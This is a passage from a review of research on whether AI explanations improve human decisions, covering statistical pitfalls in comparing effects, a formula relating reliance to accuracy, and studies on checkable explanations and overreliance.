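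The gap between feature attributions and counterfactuals is 0.11 − (−0.02) = 0.13. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the two standard errors are roughly 0.17 / 3.92 = 0.043 and 0.47 / 3.92 = 0.120. The uncertainties combine as squares:

√(0.043² + 0.120²) ≈ 0.127

The interval for the difference is 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.127, or about −0.12 to 0.38. This assumes the two averages are independent, which is only approximately true because some experiments tested several types of explanation. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, feature attributions could be anywhere from about one point worse than counterfactuals to nearly four points better.

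An interval this wide doesn't show that the types are equally good either. Haag's data are too imprecise to rank the types, and they are consistent with a difference between types several times larger than the average effect of explanations. His statement that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance is therefore too strong.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described the general mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). People can make it even when the p-values are far apart. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman considers two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. The gap between the two estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Most readers would still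 call the first result strong evidence and the second a failure.

The same mistake can make an explanation appear to help only some users. Suppose an explanation helps novices and experts equally, and a trial has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each group. Half of these trials will find a significant effect in exactly one group. Researchers could then wrongly report that the explanation works only for novices or only for experts.

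### Many outcomes and many subgroups

Experiments on explanations usually measure more than accuracy. A researcher might also test overreliance, underreliance, decision time, perceived difficulty, understanding, satisfaction and three scales of trust, which makes ten tests. If the explanation changes none of these, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. With independent tests, the chance of at least one is

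1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a researcher compares four explanation formats with unexplained advice on ten outcomes, she runs 40 tests. With a p-value threshold of 0.05 and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87% if the tests were independent. Answers from the same people are often correlated, so the true risk is usually lower, but it remains well above 5%. She can avoid the problem by naming one main outcome in advance or, if she runs ten tests, keep the overall risk to about 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.005 for each.

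Meta-analysts face the same problem when they look for moderators, the features that the size of an effect depends on. Vaccaro and colleagues tested ten moderators of synergy, their measure of whether people and AI together beat the better of the two. Five were significant at the 5% level. The type of data and whether people or the AI did better alone had p-values below 0.001, so they also pass the stricter threshold of 0.005. The type of task (0.006) narrowly misses it, and the year of publication (0.015) and the type of AI (0.026) miss it by more. That threshold is harsh for a preregistered review, but it separates the two best-supported moderators from the rest.

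Subgroups that researchers choose after seeing the data are harder to judge, because readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried. In a caricature from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a disappointed researcher gets p = 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages, and gets p = 0.048. A researcher studying AI explanations could more plausibly split people by age, education, numeracy, knowledge of AI or enjoyment of hard thinking. Testing whether the effect differs by each of these five traits gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and choosing where to divide each scale raises that chance further.

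Cochrane treats subgroup findings of this kind as hypotheses for later studies to test. They can still be right, so a researcher who finds one by accident has good reason to run a second experiment.

### Why group differences need larger samples

Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. If explanations raise accuracy by two points among novices and five among experts, the interaction is three points.

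An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect. To estimate the average effect of explanations, a researcher compares two halves of her sample, those with explanations and those without. To estimate the interaction between explanations and expertise, she divides the sample into quarters and compares the effect of explanations on experts with their effect on novices. Each quarter has fewer people and all four averages contribute error, so the standard error doubles. As Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), she needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and 16 times as many if it is half as large.

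The table applies his reasoning to an average effect of 0.09, with equal numbers of novices and experts and 80% power:

| Effect for novices | Effect for experts | Interaction | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.045 | 62,000 |
| 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.09 | 15,500 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3,900 |
| −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 970 |

The effects in the first row are rounded. Gelman considers the first pattern, in which the effect varies between groups but not greatly, a reasonable default. The last pattern, in which explanations harm one group and help the other, takes far fewer people to detect, but Cochrane describes such reversals as rare in medical research. They may be more common with explanations, since a format that novices can follow could distract experts, but studies would need to test for this.

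A trial of 288 people, the size of Cau and Spano's loan experiment, has 80% power only for interactions of about 0.66 standard deviations or more, even with only four groups. That is seven times the average effect of explanations. A smaller trial can still find a significant interaction, but it will probably greatly overestimate its size. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and that the interactions it detects will look more than three times as large as they are.

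### Why counting positive studies misleads

Readers often summarize a mixed literature by counting studies, as in "three of ten studies found an improvement". McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this vote counting and consider it unacceptable when the count depends on statistical significance. When studies are counted that way, a small study that could easily have missed a real benefit counts as evidence of no benefit.

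If 30 experiments each have 100 people per group and the true effect is 0.09, about three will report a significant gain and 27 will not. A reviewer who counts these results will wrongly conclude that explanations seldom help. With 300 experiments, the count would be about 28 to 272, and the reviewer would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Pooling the data from the original 30 experiments would detect the effect about 94% of the time. Counting how many clinical studies found that explanations raised accuracy has the same weakness.

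McKenzie and Brennan accept counting how many estimates fall above zero, regardless of statistical significance. In this example, about 22 of the 30 estimates would be above zero, more than chance alone would usually produce. Such a count can show that an effect exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

### When a moderator stands for something else

Nobody randomly assigns people to one study rather than another, so if explanations appear to work better in some studies than in others, any other difference between the studies could be the cause.

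A meta-analysis might find that explanations help doctors more than paid online participants. If the doctors read scans with heatmaps while the online participants judged loan applications with bar charts, expertise could explain the difference, but so could the task, the format, or how much the participants cared about being right. Statisticians call such features confounded, because the data cannot separate their effects. Cochrane gives an example from leukaemia treatment, where transplants from siblings might succeed more often when the donor is a certain age. This is probably because the patient's age affects success and siblings tend to be close in age.

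Vaccaro and colleagues found that publication year was a significant moderator. It must reflect some other difference between the studies, since a date cannot change how well people work with an AI. Researchers may have used better models or different tasks in later years. Vaccaro and colleagues note that most researchers also built their own platforms and materials, which adds unrecorded differences. They suspect that some moderators have an effect only in combination, such as explanations with a particular type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

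Comparing studies can also miss a real moderator. Suppose people who know more about AI benefit much more from explanations, but every study recruits a similar mix of participants. Average knowledge will be nearly the same in every study, so comparing study averages will show no relationship, and detecting it would require data on individual participants.

Comparisons within one experiment avoid much of this. Haag's average is slightly higher for feature attributions (0.11) than for example-based explanations (0.07), but the order can change when researchers test both types on the same task. According to his appendix, examples worked better in one paper with pictures of objects and dogs and in another with mushrooms. It also lists a third paper, on neurological diagnosis, in which explanations didn't consistently improve accuracy. These results don't establish that examples are better in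 general, but they suggest that the order of the averages may depend on which tasks researchers happened to use with each type.

### Checks for a claimed difference

These questions apply to any claim that explanations work better for one group, format or measure.

- **Did the researchers test the difference itself?** Cochrane's *Synthesizing the results of included studies* requires reviewers who compare subgroups to use a formal test.
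- **Did they predict it?** ICEMAN, a checklist for judging subgroup claims, begins by asking whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, according to *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*.
- **How many differences did they look for?** Cochrane suggests a stricter significance level for reviewers who examine more than one or two characteristics.
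- **Did they have enough participants?** *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* recommends sample sizes for 12 types of interaction, including those where an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses.
- **How large is the difference, and how uncertain?** Cochrane tells reviewers to interpret the estimate and its interval instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.
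- **Does the evidence come from within experiments?** *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* asks researchers to report differences within trials separately from differences between trials.
- **Does the result depend on a few doubtful choices?** Cochrane recommends repeating the analysis without studies at high risk of bias, and with other reasonable decisions about borderline cases.

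## Why following advice more often can leave accuracy unchanged

Explanations often make people follow an AI's advice more. This leads to more correct decisions when the advice is right and fewer when it is wrong, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Two experiments can therefore find opposite effects on accuracy because one uses a more accurate AI than the other, even if explanations change people's behaviour in the same way in both.

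### Accuracy in a two-option task

Suppose a loan officer has to accept or reject 100 applications, and the AI's advice is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows right advice 85% of the time, which gives her 68 correct decisions. She follows wrong advice 55% of the time, so she rejects it on nine of the other 20 applications. Those nine decisions are also correct because there are only two options, so her accuracy is 77%.

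If a is the AI's accuracy, c is how often the person follows right advice and w is how often she follows wrong advice, then

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Now suppose explanations make the advice more convincing, so that c rises from 0.85 to 0.90 and w from 0.55 to 0.75. She gains four correct decisions among the 80 applications and loses four among the 20. Her accuracy is still 77%, although she now follows 87 of the 100 recommendations instead of 79. With a better or worse AI, the same change in behaviour has a different result:

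| AI's accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 83.5% | +2.5 |
| 80% | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| 60% | 69% | 64% | −5 |

If Δc and Δw are the changes in c and w, accuracy changes by a × Δc − (1 − a) × Δw. It stays the same when

Δw / Δc = a / (1 − a), or equivalently a = Δw / (Δc + Δw)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, each extra percentage point of following right advice offsets four extra points of following wrong advice. At 90% it offsets nine, and at 60% only one and a half. The same explanation can therefore improve people's decisions if the AI is accurate enough and worsen them if it isn't.

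This also affects how well laboratory results carry over to real use. Researchers often include extra wrong advice to measure overreliance, as Cau and Spano did in their loan trial. Their AI was normally right 83% of the time, but only 62.5% of the time on the eight loans that counted. Explanations with the effects in the example would raise accuracy by about 0.8 of a percentage point at the normal rate, but lower it by 4.4 points on those eight loans.

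The calculation assumes that people's behaviour doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, which is only roughly true. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people follow a highly accurate AI too much and a less accurate one too little. The formula also needs a correction for tasks with more than two options. In those tasks, someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, so following wrong advice lowers accuracy less than it does with two options.

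Nobody knows how much of the disagreement between published results comes from differences in AI accuracy, which Haag was unable to test.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks in which people could not do well just by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer reviews or Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers selected items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

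After screening, each condition had about 100 people. The advice-only group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT answers.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% unaided, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. The one-point drop with highlights could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out highlights raising accuracy by much more than half a point. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the LSAT either. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations.

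This small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on the reviews it got right would offset a drop of 5.25 points on those it got wrong. People could therefore follow wrong advice much more often with almost no change in overall accuracy.

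On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. Because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews, the improvement added less than one percentage point to overall accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce overreliance with explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, participants saw only the evidence for the AI's answer. When it was low, they also saw evidence for the other answer, and they followed the advice less often. Accuracy still didn't improve significantly, partly because low-confidence advice was usually right. For both sets of reviews, 25 recommendations fell below the confidence threshold, and 18 of those were correct. If people become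 equally less likely to follow all 25, they will, on average, make 18 new mistakes for every seven they avoid.

A later reanalysis of the LSAT results supports this reading. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the accuracy lost by following the AI too much or too little overall from the accuracy lost by following it on the wrong questions. They calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she chose the AI's answer over the person's as often as participants did, but always on the questions where this was most likely to improve accuracy.

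Participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Telling people to follow the AI less would therefore have helped little unless they could also identify which answers to reject. Guo and colleagues calculated their main benchmark from the same answers they used to judge participants, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do in practice, but they reached the same conclusions with a stricter method.

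### More following of right advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary sentences raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). The share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.515).

The direct test found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). The two earlier p-values therefore don't show that explanations helped people recognise right advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

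With explanations, people followed right advice an estimated 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. In a two-option task, those estimates imply that explanations would improve accuracy if the AI is right more than about 33% of the time (2.3 / 7.0), which includes any AI that is right more than half the time. But the interval for wrong advice allows a rise of up to about 8.5 points, which would put the break-even at about 64%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the explanations would help people who use an AI that is right 60% of the time.

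The experiment supported the prediction that explanations would increase appropriate reliance. The result illustrates a weakness of using one overall score. If most of the advice in an experiment is right, people can raise the share of advice they handle correctly just by following more of it.

### More weight for inaccurate ratings

In a hiring experiment, explanations changed behaviour only when the AI was wrong. For *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (*International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV, saw the AI's rating of the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own rating on the same scale. Three of the AI's ratings were accurate and three were 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%.

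Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the rating. For the inaccurate ratings, the researchers made the bars too negative as well. One applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both as lowering his rating. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to compare the chart with the CV and notice that something was wrong.

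Participants' ratings were on average about 15 points away from the AI's accurate ratings and 27 points away from its inaccurate ones, so people partly corrected for the errors. Seeing the charts made almost no difference to how far people were from the accurate ratings, but it kept them closer to the inaccurate ones, by about a third of a standard deviation.

In the formula, c stayed about the same while w rose. If that pattern held in a two-option task, explanations would lower accuracy with any AI that ever makes mistakes.

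One reason for caution is that this result comes from an exploratory analysis, which Hunsicker and colleagues ran after finding no support for their prediction that explanations would make errors more noticeable. They had, however, mentioned in their advance plan that explanations might simply convince people. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between accurate and inaccurate ratings, but their test statistic (F = 7.40, with 1 and 216 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence. The AI's errors were also unusually large, all in the same direction, and grouped in a block of three applicants, so smaller or more scattered errors might produce a different result.

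### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how these reasons affect people who don't know the answer. The researchers counted any supporting detail as an explanation, whether or not it reflected how the language model reached its answer.

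The researchers began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. Participants said that explanations, contradictions and sources affected how much they relied on the answers, so the researchers tested these features in a larger experiment.

In that experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Of the four right answers, one came alone, one with an explanation, one with links to sources, and one with both, and the four wrong answers were divided the same way. Participants did not learn whether their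 own answers were correct.

The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. Each question had two possible answers, so the formula also gives the accuracy we would expect if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy, Theta right 50% | Expected accuracy, Theta right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
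| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for right answers, where agreement rose by 11 percentage points. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, with a standard error of about three points, so that rise could be due to chance. On these estimates, adding an explanation to a bare answer would raise accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. The 11-point rise may be partly due to the study design. Each person saw answers with and without explanations, and a bare answer may look worse to someone who has just read a detailed one. In comments afterwards, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

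Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). All the sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of chatbot links. Participants opened them only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any.

The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, where Theta was right half the time. By the formula, adding an explanation to the sources would increase users' accuracy once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues also note that sources alone could give lower accuracy than sources with explanations when the AI knows much more than its users.

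The questions were also unusually hard. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and without any explanation or sources, participants in the study agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. People who know more about a subject might be better at spotting bad explanations.

Some of the explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. For example, one of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, and the difference from 69.7% could be chance. A visible contradiction therefore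 seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but there is little evidence that it made people more careful than they would have been with no explanation.

Even this comparison is uncertain because the contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Those three questions may also have differed from the others in ways that made people more doubtful.

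### When blind reliance raises accuracy

Users can still gain a lot by following advice more often when the AI is much more accurate than they are, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens when people can't tell right advice from wrong and so follow both equally often. If f is the share of advice they follow, the formula becomes

accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × f

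With an AI that is right 90% of the time, raising f from 70% to 90% raises accuracy from 66% to 82%. The person makes 16 more correct decisions per hundred without learning which advice to reject. Following advice blindly more often raises expected accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time, but never above the AI's own accuracy.

Following advice more often is riskier for someone who can already spot some of the AI's errors. Before she saw any explanations, the loan officer in the first example followed 85% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. If she always followed the AI, she would do better with an AI that is right more than 75% of the time and worse with a less accurate one.

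Many early successes for explanations came from tasks in which the AI was far better than its users. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies and conclude that in every one the AI would have done better without the person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, almost anything that makes people follow the AI more will look helpful, whether or not it gives them useful information.

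If accuracy is all that matters, this counts as the explanation helping. A patient who gets the right treatment because an explanation persuaded the doctor is no worse off than one whose doctor understood the AI's reasoning. Some people also reject good advice because they underestimate the AI, and an explanation that makes them follow it more corrects that mistake.

But the reason for the gain matters if the AI changes. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With a cautionary explanation, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, and reject every wrong recommendation. With a persuasive explanation, they follow 90% of the advice, and every recommendation they reject is right. If people kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates and the AI's accuracy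 fell to 50%, their own accuracy would rise to 71% with the cautionary explanation and fall to 43% with the persuasive one. If the AI's accuracy instead rose to 90%, theirs would be 49% with the cautionary explanation and 77% with the persuasive one.

An AI that is accurate on average can also do badly in some cases. Suppose it is right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for the one applicant in ten who recently moved from abroad. An explanation with the same effects as in the loan example would make people's decisions 2.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but five points less accurate for recent arrivals.

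Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. With the 90%-accurate AI in that example, explanations prevent 4.5 mistakes in every 100 decisions because people follow more correct advice, but cause two because people also follow more incorrect advice. If the new mistakes are on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as the ones prevented, the explanations do more harm than good. This could happen in medicine, for example, if the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers and people's errors are mostly unnecessary follow-up tests.

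Organisations often have a person make the final decision so that someone can catch the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues call it "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught" if explanations merely reassure doctors and other experts into agreeing more readily. If the only aim is to make people follow a very accurate AI, letting it decide alone would be more accurate and cost less, although law or ethics may rule that out.

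There may also be simpler ways to get the same benefit. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged hotel reviews with advice from a more accurate AI. Some saw a heatmap over the words and others a statement of the AI's accuracy. Both groups lost a similar amount of accuracy by following the AI too much or too little, but those who saw the accuracy figure were better at choosing when to follow it and made more correct decisions overall. A developer who wants people to use a strong AI better should therefore test an explanation against a plain statement of how often the AI is right.

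## Whether the explanation lets the user check the answer

Knowing how often an AI is right helps people decide how much to rely on it overall, but not which of its answers to reject. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps people make that second decision only if it lets them check the answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. Both had worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Their theory is about complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

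### A route through a maze and a bar chart for a loan

Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a way through, and an AI answers yes. Without an explanation, she can either accept the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI marks its route, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, no matter how the AI found the route or how often it makes mistakes. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

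Checkable answers are useful even from a poor AI. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is the person's accuracy alone, and she recognises every right answer and solves the rest herself, then

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the task is to pick the right label for a picture from 1,000 options. The AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%, but together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would reach 96%. Both totals assume the person does equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

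Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a loan, and the longest bar in its chart is for a missing credit history. The loan officer can confirm that the applicant has no credit history and see that this pushed the model toward rejection, but neither fact shows whether he would repay. To judge that, she still has to weigh his income, the size of the loan and everything else, as she did before she saw the chart. The chart may only make her more confident if it matches her own view, and Fok and Weld expect that she will often explain the difference away if it doesn't.

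A feature attribution can expose a mistake, for example when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. An AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so its explanation doesn't look wrong. The AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a user who notices this may reject the answer.

Explanations in the same format can differ in how far they let people check the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough for a user to check an answer about his birthplace. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to check whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

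Some explanations allow only partial checking. A marked route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the maze has no way through, since another route may exist. Fok and Weld also predict that a route missing its last tenth could still help enough. If users must decide which of three exits has the shortest route, they predict that marking the shortest route to each exit would produce complementary performance, but marking only one route would not. Experiments could prove these predictions wrong.

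### How well the theory fits earlier studies

Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the answer:

| Could people check the answer? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but advice with a confidence score achieved it too |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The five successes came from trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Most of the 21 failures involved feature attributions on tasks such as predicting income or reoffending.

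Fok and Weld's classification fits the results perfectly, but they already knew the results when they sorted the studies, and they give no rule that someone else could apply. For example, they classify one set of written arguments about long documents as uncheckable and an interactive set as checkable. That may be right, but a person who hadn't seen the results might have sorted them differently. The successes also came from puzzles and questions with definite answers, so the type of task could account for the pattern just as well as whether the explanations are checkable. The maze study is a doubtful success because none of its participants solved the test mazes without the AI.

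The theory would lose support if an explanation that people can't use to check answers still produced complementary performance when advice alone did not. It would also lose support if an explanation made checking easy and accurate but didn't help.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reports that heatmaps over the words raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), although nobody can check an answer with random highlights. This contradicts Fok and Weld's broader claim that explanations are useful only to the extent that they allow checking. It doesn't refute their main claim, because the AI was much more accurate than its users, so the improvement isn't evidence of complementary performance.

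The same paper criticises their theory. It proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the facts of the case and the AI's answer, because the explanation is calculated from those facts and that answer, so it contains no new information. Explanations can therefore help people only by making information easier to use. Making an answer easier to check is one way, but there are others. For example, a statement of the AI's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't confirm any single answer, but it can prompt people to use their own knowledge when the AI is unreliable.

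### Judging an explanation before the experiment

Designers can use the theory only if they can tell in advance whether an explanation will let people check answers. Fok and Weld suggest a partial test from research on human groups. In 1986, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis listed four conditions under which one person can demonstrate a correct answer to others:

- The group shares the language or rules of the problem.
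- It has enough information to solve the problem.
- Those who can't solve it can still recognise a correct solution.
- The person who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to show it.

They found that when a problem meets these conditions, as many mathematical puzzles do, a group needs only one member with the right answer to solve it. The list is much older than the experiments on AI explanations, so nobody designed it to fit their results. A designer could apply it before running a study. Loan decisions fail the second condition, because an application doesn't contain enough information to show whether the applicant will repay.

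*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes a way to estimate how much an explanation could improve decisions. Researchers first ask people to make decisions without the explanation. They then calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with those decisions and the explanation than with the decisions alone. For Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, this gain was close to zero for every type of explanation, except for one type on the book reviews. The actual effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. For the fake hotel reviews, the estimated gain was larger, and explanations improved accuracy.

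The method would have given useful predictions for both experiments, but the researchers applied it only to these two, whose results they already knew. It also doesn't explain why random highlights, which carry no information about the review, helped almost as much as real ones.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, while solving the problem or checking the answer takes time and thought. People weigh that effort against the benefit of being right.

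In a simplified version, suppose the AI is wrong with probability e, a right answer is worth b, and a user who checks finds and corrects every mistake. The average benefit of checking is then e × b, so checking is worthwhile only if that benefit outweighs the effort. A good explanation reduces the effort, and a larger reward for a right answer raises the benefit. A more accurate AI lowers the benefit, so people should check it less.

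Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, using suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the studies, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the route to it. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

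The table compares overreliance between conditions. The differences are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Mazes | People | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only against marked route | Easy (10 × 10) | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Advice only against marked route | Medium (25 × 25) | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
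| Advice only against marked route | Hard (50 × 50) | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions against marked route | Medium | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions against marked route | Hard | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Advice only against marked route, with bonuses | Hard | 114 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

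On hard mazes, marked routes clearly reduced overreliance, and a later study with new participants found the same. In an exploratory analysis, the marked routes also improved people's accuracy. This is good evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong advice.

The evidence that the benefit depends on difficulty is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues found an effect on hard mazes and none on easy or medium ones, which fits their prediction but doesn't establish that the effects differ. From their figures, the hard-maze effect is about 1.6 larger than the easy-maze effect, with an interval of roughly −0.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

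There is stronger evidence that ease of checking matters. The written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route as the marked line, but participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. Participants given these directions followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. One weakness is that the researchers recruited this group separately and compared it with participants from the first study.

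In a small follow-up, the marked route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. But the colour change revealed the AI's mistake, and a real system that could detect such mistakes could correct them instead.

The bonus study varied how much people earned for a right answer. The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so correcting every mistake would add an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. As predicted, people followed wrong advice less often at the higher rate.

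In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between two options. One was a maze with only the AI's suggestion, which paid 100 credits. The other was a maze that also came with an explanation, which paid less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People would give up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a marked route than for written directions.

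Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. They suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save effort and that the arguments about the law school questions were too hard to follow. Both are plausible, but if researchers can always blame an easy task or a difficult explanation, no result can count against the account. They need to measure separately how much effort the task and the explanation require. One way is to ask what people would give up for an explanation, though they might also give something up for one that only reassures them.

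All the wrong routes visibly broke the rules of the maze, but most real explanations of wrong answers contain no such obvious mistake. The experiments therefore show what explanations can do under very favourable conditions.

### Convincing reasons and the evidence behind them

In fact-checking, an AI can give a written reason for its answer, the source material, or both. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge whether 20 claims each were true. The claims came from a game in which people try to write statements that will fool others. The explanations came from the language model GPT-3.5, which got 78% of the claims right.

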